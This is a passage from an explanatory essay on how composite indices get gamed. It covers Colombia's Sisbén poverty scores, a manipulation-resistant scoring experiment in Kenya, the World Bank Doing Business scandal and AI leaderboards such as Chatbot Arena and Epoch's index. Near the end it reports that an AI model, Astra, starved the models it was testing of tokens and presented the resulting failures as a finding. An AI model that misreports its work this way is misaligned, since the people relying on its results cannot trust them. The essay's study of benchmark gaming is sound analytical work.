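A cluster of families below 47 could have had other causes, and Camacho and Conover tested several:

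- **The formula.** They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and the score each would give. The counts had no jump at 47.
- **The recession of 1999.** They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not decide anyone's benefits. The scores were smooth around 47, even in 2003, when the official scores had a large drop.
- **Who was interviewed.** Towns might have interviewed richer areas first and poorer ones later. The mix of neighbourhoods within towns stayed fairly constant, however, and the towns interviewing later were not significantly poorer.

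A recession or a change in the interviews could also lower families' scores in general, but neither would make the scores stop exactly at the cut-off. Together, the surveys and the timing make a strong case for manipulation. Nobody has made a comparable case about the peaks in countries' Human Development Index scores.

The evidence about the mayors' motives is weaker. In the six months before an election, the drop at 47 was about 0.18 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation increase in the closeness of the previous contest. In the same months a year earlier, the estimate was 0.07. Camacho and Conover treat the contrast as support for an electoral motive, but both estimates are imprecise and the difference could be chance.

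Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores lowered, which cost around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They note that the manipulation would be less harmful if the formula had wrongly excluded people who needed help. Sisbén's second version, introduced in 2003, had new questions and a secret formula. Secrecy made it harder for officials to aim for the cut-off, but other researchers found that individuals manipulated the second version too.

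### Weighting measures by what they cost to fake

Index designers usually consider how well each component predicts the outcome that matters. The experience of Sisbén suggests they should also consider how hard each one is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built that difficulty into a scoring formula and tested it in Kenya.

They assume that small changes in behaviour are cheap and that the cost rises with the square of the change. A person keeps faking until one more unit costs as much as it earns. In the simplest case, this gives:

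- Change in behaviour = skill at gaming × weight ÷ faking cost
- Points gained = weight × change in behaviour = skill at gaming × weight² ÷ faking cost

Halving a component's weight therefore means people can gain only a quarter as many points by faking it. Under the formula, if everyone were equally good at faking, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. Errors arise because some people are better at faking than others. Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights that predict best after people have responded to them.

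The weights that give the best description can be a very bad choice once money depends on them. In a simulation designed to show how ordinary methods can fail, the standard formula had an average squared error of 0.27 when behaviour stayed the same and 3,961 after people responded. The robust formula was less accurate when behaviour stayed the same, with an error of 9.2, but its error was only 1.9 after people responded. Repeatedly updating the standard formula eventually worked, but it took more than a thousand rounds to come close.

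For the experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The researchers first paid people for one behaviour at a time to measure how hard each was to fake. An extra cent per text message led people to send about 25 more texts a week, whereas an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Incoming messages and calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones because they require someone else's help. The variability of call lengths was harder to fake than the average.

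In later weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about ten dollars, if the app classified them as having a high income. In other weeks, the app rewarded them for seeming intelligent or for being active phone users. Richer people tended to send fewer texts, so the standard formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text. Because texting is easy to change, the robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents. By the rule above, the smaller deduction cuts the possible gain from faking by a factor of nearly 14. Outgoing calls, which were about 17 times as hard to fake, kept most of their weight.

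Some participants saw the formula and some did not. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, for all three targets together.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the formula | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.93 | $4.31 |

When participants knew the formula, the robust version's error was 13 percent lower than the standard version's. It was already 5 percent lower when the formula was secret, so resistance to manipulation explains only part of the gap. Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23 percent and the robust formula's by 13 percent, which is probably the fairer comparison. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage after disclosure was only about 5 percent, based on fewer than 200 weekly results. Phone use was also a poor guide to income to begin with, explaining about 2 percent of the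 differences between people.

The result supports choosing and weighting components by how hard they are to fake, but that depends on who is faking them. A family that wants to look poorer may find it easier to hide a television than to replace its brick walls. An official at a keyboard can change either answer in the same few seconds. Weights based on what families can fake would have done little against the 45,000 identical interviews in Colombia. Independent visits to some of the homes would have exposed that fraud.

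Niehaus and others, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that adding poverty indicators can make targeting worse when the officials running a programme are corrupt, because the extra indicators make it harder for outsiders to verify who is eligible. A short list of conditions that a neighbour or an auditor can check may therefore work better than a long one that fits poverty more closely.

Few governments could run an experiment like the one in Nairobi before choosing a formula. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and staff who had not worked on the study, to predict how participants would respond to payments. The respondents' estimates of the faking costs had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, so they could judge fairly well which behaviours would be easier to fake, but they generally expected faking to be easier than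 it was.

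## The World Bank's Doing Business index

The staff who published the World Bank's Doing Business index altered the data themselves for four countries in the 2018 and 2020 editions, whereas in Kenya and Colombia people distorted figures that they reported to someone else. Investigators later used emails, interviews and building-entry records to work out how the staff had done it.

The index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. It is a good test of whether a basket of measures resists gaming, even though it didn't measure welfare. It covered many subjects, the World Bank published its method, and heads of government openly tried to climb the ranking.

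### How ten topics became one rank

The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020*, the last edition, ranked 190 economies on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting electricity and paying taxes. The Bank's internal auditors counted 41 indicators and about 490,000 data points a year, or roughly 2,600 per economy (*Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report*, 2020). The Bank rescaled the indicators to run from 0 to 100 between goalposts, as in the Human Development Index, and took the simple average of the ten topic scores.

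The answers came from experts in each country, not from a sample of businesses. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*, the Bank asked these experts about a hypothetical firm that obeyed every rule, and its staff then debated and edited the answers. A government could therefore gain points by changing a rule that few real firms followed, and the scores depended a good deal on the staff's judgement.

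### Governments that aimed at the rank

Rwanda's president set up a government unit to raise the country's score, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, campaigned for re-election on his country's rise in the index. The Bank counted 3,800 reforms in areas the index covered. It also used the index as a condition or a measure of success for $15 billion in loans.

Much of this was what the Bank wanted. If a government issues building permits faster in order to climb a ranking, builders still get their permits sooner. But a country could also climb without changing much. India rose from 130th in 2016 to 63rd in 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China Leapfrogs France for Ease of Doing Business* (2019). When researchers at the Center for Global Development held the method as constant as they could, they found only a modest rise under Modi.

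The World Bank (2020) reported that China rose from 78th to 31st in two editions with the Bank's technical help, but the starting figure of 78th was false. The Bank surveyed only Beijing and Shanghai, so reforms in those two cities were enough to raise China's score. In late 2019 the government ordered every other city to copy the reforms, which would have spread any benefits beyond Beijing and Shanghai.

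### China's seven places

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and it needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained for months that their country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell to 85th. Its score had risen, but the countries ranked near it had improved more.

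A manager approved that version for printing on October 16. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to try adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. On October 18 the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took over and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. A team member then suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of their weighted average. This didn't work either, because the Bank surveyed two cities in ten other large countries and the new rule would have raised those countries' scores too. Paul Romer, who became the Bank's chief economist before these events, wonders in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* whether the staff proposed it because they expected it to fail.

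According to the investigators, on October 19 Georgieva asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, to oversee the report's completion. He and a few of the team's managers looked for answers that were open to reasonable question and that they could change without affecting other countries. They chose three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, which had no equivalent elsewhere and whose effect experts disagreed about. The team had given China partial credit for the law and now gave it more. They also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes. China's score rose from 64.5 to 65.3, which put it back in 78th place.

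### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan

By 2019 Djankov was a director in the department that produced the index. The draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and found the data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The United Arab Emirates had a tax system similar to Saudi Arabia's, so the team changed the Emirati figures to match.

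Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on its business climate, and Djankov had said in a speech there that the advice would produce large gains. Djankov told the investigators that the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

Azerbaijan lost points after Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the experts who answered the questionnaires. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had three of them left out. He also brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors after he learned that it would hurt Azerbaijan.

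Rao (2020), in *WB comes out with corrected Doing Business rankings*, gives the ranks from the Bank's later corrections.

| Edition and country | What the staff altered | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, China | Starting a business, legal rights in lending, paying taxes | 78 | 85 |
| 2020, Saudi Arabia | One extra legal-rights point, less time to comply with a new sales tax | 62 | 63 |
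| 2020, United Arab Emirates | Less time to comply with the tax | 16 | 16 |
| 2020, Azerbaijan | Three reforms not counted | 34 | 28 |

Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that the corrections changed Saudi Arabia's rank by only one place, but that it was no longer the most improved country. The corrections also put Azerbaijan among the ten most improved.

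Azerbaijan's case is harder to judge than the others. If Djankov was right about the experts, the Bank would have been wrong to accept their answers. But it had no written rule for such cases. Djankov cited an unwritten one called the "Uzbekistan Protocol", which some of his colleagues did not recognise as established. An index needs some way to overrule suspicious data, or governments could coach the people who fill in the questionnaires. Without written conditions for using that power, though, an official can use it against a country he distrusts, and several employees thought Djankov was doing that.

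The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said that managers had pressured them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had complied. Many feared retaliation, especially consultants on short contracts, some of whom could have lost the right to stay in the United States.

### What the accused said

Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). According to Reuters, she denied pressing anyone to change China's rank and rejected any link to the Bank's search for capital. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for a wish to improve it. Djankov said he had no role in revising the 2018 edition and did not remember an email in which he praised the altered version and approved its publication.

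Shantayanan Devarajan, the senior director who oversaw the index in 2017, also disputed the account. According to Rappler, he said that Georgieva had asked staff to verify China's figures "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business", and that the lawyers had left out those words. He said he never felt pressure, and that some of the changes corrected errors or were matters of judgement. But Machen and colleagues report that in his interview he acknowledged managers had made "judgment calls" to suit geopolitical considerations.

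The IMF's board concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, according to MercoPress's *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina* (2021).

The evidence that staff altered the figures without good reason is much stronger than the evidence about who wanted them altered. Before WilmerHale began, the Bank's own research department had found that neither the method nor any new information justified the changes, and the internal auditors had confirmed its findings. Nobody reported hearing Georgieva ask for a false figure, so the case against her depends on the sequence of events. She took charge after the team had finished the ranking, and the team then tried one alternative after another and stopped when China's rank improved.

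### Chile, where the method moved

An earlier dispute was about the formula. In January 2018 Romer told *The Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had unfairly lowered Chile's rank, and that the political motives of staff might have tainted the index. The Oakland Institute's *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings* recounts that Chile had moved between 25th and 57th since 2006, falling under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and rising under her conservative rival, Sebastián Piñera. Romer's *Doing Business* calculated that Chile had dropped by more than 20 places since 2013 in the published rankings, but by only five with the method held constant.

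Augusto Lopez-Claros, a former University of Chile professor who had directed the work, called the charge "wholly without merit", Pulse Nigeria reported. He said the changes partly followed the advice of an outside panel in 2013. Romer soon withdrew the suggestion of manipulation and resigned 12 days after the interview.

The Bank then commissioned an audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, compared Chile's questionnaires with the Bank's database for the 2015 to 2017 editions and recalculated the scores. They found no discrepancies and concluded that nobody had manipulated Chile's data. They also measured what each new method did to its scores. These are the effects in the 2015 edition:

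| Topic | Chile, old method to new | Average country, old method to new |
|---|---|---|
| Getting credit | 68.8 to 50.0 | 55.4 to 43.5 |
| Protecting minority investors | 66.7 to 60.0 | 51.5 to 50.2 |
| Resolving insolvency | 31.5 to 47.0 | 38.0 to 42.2 |
| **Overall score** | **72.8 to 71.8** | **61.2 to 60.3** |

The changes to Chile's three topic scores add up to −10.0, which divided by ten gives the one-point fall in its overall score. The average country lost almost as much. Over all three editions, the new methods lowered Chile's score by only about 0.4 points more than the average country's. This seems too little to explain the difference between Romer's two figures, since 0.8 points moved China by just seven places. But a country's rank also depends on the scores of the countries ranked near it, and those near Chile may have gained more than the average country.

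Other writers at the Center for Global Development thought the affair was overblown. They put the largest differences in Chile's rank at around ten places, which is small compared with the margins of error in similar indices.

The audit makes a deliberate plot against Chile unlikely, but it can't show that the designers ignored the effect on the ranking when they chose new methods. The Center for Global Development argued that if an innocent change had put Chile first in the world, the team would surely have looked at it again.

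Morck and Shou also concluded that the Bank's thorough reviews made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate a single country's data. They wrote this in June 2018, eight months after the Bank's staff had manipulated China's data in an edition that the audit did not cover.

### Why ten topics gave so little protection

Because the index averages ten topics, a false figure in one counts for only a tenth as much as it would on a one-topic index. But averaging also brings countries' scores closer together, so smaller changes can move a rank. If the topic scores are equally spread out and unrelated to one another, the overall scores vary only about a third as much as the scores on any one topic (1 ÷ √10, or 0.32). In that case, to gain the same number of places as on a one-topic index, someone who can alter only one topic has to move it about three times as far, while someone who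 can alter all ten has to move each only about a third as far. Real topic scores are partly related, which reduces the advantage of being able to alter all ten.

A basket can therefore make gaming harder for a ministry that controls one figure but easier for an editor who controls them all. Djankov and the managers could search the whole index for debatable answers, and they needed only three. The credit topic, for example, was scored from two checklists totaling 20 points. If all the points counted equally, one more point raised the topic score by five points and the overall score by half a point. Near China's position, half a point moved a country about four places.

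The editors could also choose which cities to count, how to combine them, which reforms to recognise and when to introduce a new method. Individual judgements were much better suited to helping one country than general rules, which also helped its competitors, as the two-city proposal showed. A single measure with a simple rule, such as the fee for registering a company, would have involved fewer such judgements, but it would have covered far less of regulation.

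The Bank's checks did not stop staff from altering data. Three people were supposed to approve each topic for each country. They skipped this step in 37 percent of cases before the draft of the 2018 edition went round the Bank, but in only one of 2,221 cases for the 2020 edition. Staff still altered three countries' data in the 2020 edition. Five of the nine alterations in the two editions went through the full review. Eleven people could unlock finished data, and the system neither recorded this nor alerted the department's managers.

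### Business Ready and who should publish an index

Machen and colleagues advised the Bank to write down its procedures, keep the ranks within the team until the report was final, arrange regular outside audits and consider releasing the underlying data. They also wanted to protect the team from colleagues who sold advice to the countries the team ranked. Most employees they spoke to raised this conflict of interest.

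The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business in September 2021. The first edition of its successor, Business Ready, came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. Business Ready surveys firms as well as experts, and separately scores ten topics and three broader areas: regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice. The Bank also publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

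Business Ready, unlike Doing Business, has no overall rank. The outside panel had recommended dropping the rank in 2013, but the Bank kept it as "an important catalyst in driving reforms", according to Bretton Woods Project's *A bad business* (2013). Governments now have no single official rank to defend, although a newspaper can still easily rank countries by averaging the published scores.

Publishing the data makes it easier to catch faulty arithmetic or a rule that the Bank applied to only one country. It would probably not have exposed the extra credit for China's lending law, which would have looked like an ordinary judgement. Outsiders would need to see the earlier answer and the reason for the change to catch that. In 2020 the Bank planned to send late changes back to everyone who had seen the draft at least two weeks before publication, but those readers all worked for the Bank.

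The harder problem is that the Bank still lends to the countries it scores and depends on them for capital. The Bretton Woods Project complained in *Death of Doing Business Report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021) that the plans for a successor did not change the Bank's governance. The Center for Global Development article, whose author sat on a later panel that proposed new safeguards, concedes that these safeguards may do little to stop manipulation ordered from the top.

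Romer has proposed moving the Bank's research to an outside organisation. That would remove much of the pressure, but somebody would have to pay for the work and persuade experts in well over a hundred countries to take part. Morck and Shou thought only the World Bank had the money and standing to do it. The best-known alternatives came from the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute, which have ideological agendas and drew on the Doing Business data.

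## From one chatbot leaderboard to composite capability indices

By 2025, AI companies were competing for first place on Chatbot Arena much as governments had competed for higher rankings in Doing Business. Chatbot Arena is a public website that has ranked language models since 2023 by a single score, which its operators calculate from users' votes. Other organisations publish composite indices, which combine results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule).

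Companies can train their models to do well on a fixed test. The Arena became popular partly because its users ask whatever they like, so in principle nobody can prepare the answers in advance.

### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor then picks the better answer or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the operators use the Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, chosen to fit the recorded votes as closely as possible:

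- Chance that model A beats model B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If A is three times as strong as B, for example, users should prefer A's answer 75 percent of the time. The published score is based on the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 50 points means users prefer the leader about 57 percent of the time.

The method can rank two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as both have been matched against the same third model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works only if the operators choose matches and report results without bias, the mix of questions stays much the same, and a chain of matches connects every model to every other.

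Even a rating that met those conditions might not measure what people want to know. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that votes show how persuasive typical users find a model's answers to typical questions, which is a poor guide to how well the model does long and consequential work. This objection is about validity, meaning how far a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. It would apply even if no company tried to game the rating.

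### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. It announced that an experimental chat version of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. The version that people could download was different. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and it tended to write long, cheerful answers full of emoji.

LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also tightened its rules. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

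Meta denied training its models on test questions. It could have gotten this result without doing so, because voters preferred the experimental version. But using their votes to advertise a different model was misleading.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Llama 4 was an extreme case of something several companies were doing. Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena matches and found that some companies could test many versions of a model under false names, publish the best one's score and withdraw the rest. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from universities, and concluded that only some developers had been told private testing was possible.

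Picking the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the models are identical, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a regressional failure. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a company that tested 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points too high.

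Companies can gain more by testing versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the gain, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. The real submissions are probably a better guide, though there were only two pairs.

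This kind of luck fades as the released model collects new votes, but the company keeps what it learned about voters' tastes from testing 27 versions.

### Practising on the Arena's questions

The questions and votes are also useful for training. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Much of the difference came from how often the operators showed each company's models to voters. Training on past questions helps with future ones because users repeat themselves. About 7 percent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

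To see how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model judging the answers against those of an older Llama model. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

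| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. This is good evidence that a company can train a model to do better on the Arena. It is weaker evidence that the training was worthless, because a model can learn to write clearer answers without learning more facts. Other open-ended questions, judged by people who don't use the Arena, would have made a better comparison than the exam. The experiment also doesn't show that OpenAI or Google trained their models this way.

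The ratings also had a problem that affected companies that weren't trying to game anything. The operators had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the mix of questions changed; the share in Russian, for instance, rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to nearly 16 percent in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but had left the site early would get no credit for that ability.

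*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. It recommends that LMArena publish every score, including those of private models, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

LMArena replied that the article contained errors, and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models because outsiders could not check them, but agreed to revise how it selected models for matches. Its argument that companies choose how many models to submit would be stronger if every developer had known about private testing. LMArena could publish how many versions a company had tried without publishing their scores, so that readers could at least partly allow for luck.

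### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A composite index doesn't depend on one group of voters, but combining benchmarks is difficult because old and new models have seldom been tested on the same ones. Strong models get nearly everything right on the easy benchmarks, and weak models get nearly everything wrong on the hard ones.

The research group Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

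- Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

A small example shows how the formula can be used to predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not taken. Suppose both slopes are 1:

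1. Set the difficulty of benchmark 1 at 0, as the starting point of the scale.
2. Model X scores 50 percent on benchmark 1, so its ability is 0.
3. Model X scores 27 percent on benchmark 2, so the difficulty of benchmark 2 is 1.
4. Model Y has taken only benchmark 2 and scores 73 percent, so its ability is 2.

The formula then predicts that Y would score 88 percent on benchmark 1.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so a program looks for the closest fit. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and used WinoGrande, a fairly easy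 test of common sense, as the zero point. Epoch converts the results to a more readable scale before publishing them.

Choosing the benchmarks has much the same effect as setting weights, though nobody sets the weights directly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, even though the questions were the same. They also think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

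The index seems to be a good summary. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index had an r² of 0.85 with the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

A single number still misses some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involved interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Another Epoch analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number, which its author named "Claudiness", captured much of what the first left out. Models with a high Claudiness score are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

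### Averaging ten tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It runs the tests itself and takes a weighted average of the scores. The version it introduced in January 2026 had ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. A ten-point gain in scientific reasoning would therefore offset a ten-point loss in coding.

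This is easier to follow than Epoch's method, but the average loses its meaning over time if the tests become too easy, so Artificial Analysis has to replace them, which can change the ranking. In September 2026 many articles reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the leading independent index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that those figures came from an outdated version of the index and that the two models tied at 53 on the current one. The index was probably Artificial Analysis's, since Improvado, a marketing-data company, reported the same tie there. Neither Le Recul nor Improvado is a strong source, but the case resembles Chile's in Doing Business, where changes in the method moved the country's rank more than changes in the country itself.

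### The standings in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

Scores on this index can change after a model's release, because Epoch adds new results and refits the scale. Astra had 166 when it first took the lead, and Fable 5.1 had 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore hard to interpret without a margin of error.

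*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch improved its margins of error and can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. For Astra, that probability was 99 percent against Fable 5.1 but only 72 percent against Claude Opus 5.5. A ranking would have put Astra above both without showing that difference.

The overall score can also hide which model is better for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the model with the lower coding score.

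### Models at work in Epoch's office

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and running small experiments. Reviewers judge a model's work by the same standards as an employee's, and a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, averaged 65 percent.

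Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

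A second round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the standard, including the two at the top of the index.

This doesn't prove that companies had gamed the index. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing them with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Only training for the test is gaming. The models that did best at work in October were also at or near the top of the index, which they might not have been if their benchmark scores came mostly from such training, but six models are too few to say much about that.

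Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what people still have to do. But the average score will then understate progress, because it leaves out the tasks that models have mastered.

Another organisation's evaluation gave similar results for the leading models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it weak at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure where the strongest models would be most valuable, but a civil servant would reasonably have chosen a different basket.

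### Ten equal domains, or a penalty for the weakest

The dispute over how to average health, schooling and income has a close parallel in AI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring how close a model is to artificial general intelligence by comparing it with a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and vision, from a theory of human intelligence and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

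*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) describes this score as "non-compensatory in spirit", meaning that strengths should not make up for serious weaknesses. But the score is the sum of ten equal parts, so full marks in mathematics can offset a zero in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a model could score 90 percent and still be crippled by amnesia, and recommended looking at all ten scores.

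Fares Fourati objected to the average itself and proposed using generalised means, which have an adjustable exponent *p*:

- Generalised mean = (average of each score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which UNDP adopted in 2010. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more. The table shows an invented model that scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in one.

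| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Weak domain raised to 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One strong domain raised to 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Fourati averaged the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which brought GPT-5 down to about 24 percent. Chojecki also wanted to penalise lopsided systems, and used a weighted geometric mean of ten measures such as planning, memory and tool use.

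Fourati's argument is convincing for abilities that a job requires. An assistant that forgets every conversation can't make up for it by being better at algebra. But a mean that falls to zero whenever one domain is zero would also have stayed at zero through several years of progress in the other nine. Anand made a similar complaint about the geometric mean in the Human Development Index. Averaging over many exponents reduces this problem, but the resulting number is hard to explain.

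As with the Human Development Index, a formula that penalizes weak components also increases the reward for gaming them. In the table, a developer who raises the weak domain from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 0.02 under the arithmetic mean and 0.25 under the harmonic mean, about twelve times as much. This is a good incentive if the improvement is real, but a developer who has only drilled the model on that domain's test gets the same larger gain.

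### More varied tests, less stable rankings

Variety also makes a composite ranking less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), by Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, treats a composite benchmark as an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests disagreed about which models were best, the more the final ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered.

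The reason is easiest to see with rankings. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weaker models that rank below both A and B on the first two tests, but between them on the third. A falls to fourth on that test and its average rank becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. If A had beaten B on all three tests, adding other models could not have reversed their order.

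Averages of scores have a related weakness. Suppose model A leads model B by ten points on one test and trails by eight on another. If errors in the first test's answer key halve the gaps between models, A's lead on that test shrinks to five points and B has the higher average. Widening the goalposts for one component of UNDP's index similarly reduced that component's influence.

The current indices came after this work but have shown similar problems. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticised how Epoch's revised index handles perfect scores. The older formula shows why such scores are awkward. Its curve never reaches 100 percent, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability unless someone caps it. With a slope of 1, capping the score at 99 percent puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while capping it at 99.9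 percent puts the model 6.9 units above.

Even given Zhang and Hardt's result, a basket need not contain only similar tests. Tests that always agree would give a stable ranking, but a single test would do nearly as well. An evaluator who wants breadth has to accept that small differences in rank mean little.

### Has any basket resisted gaming?

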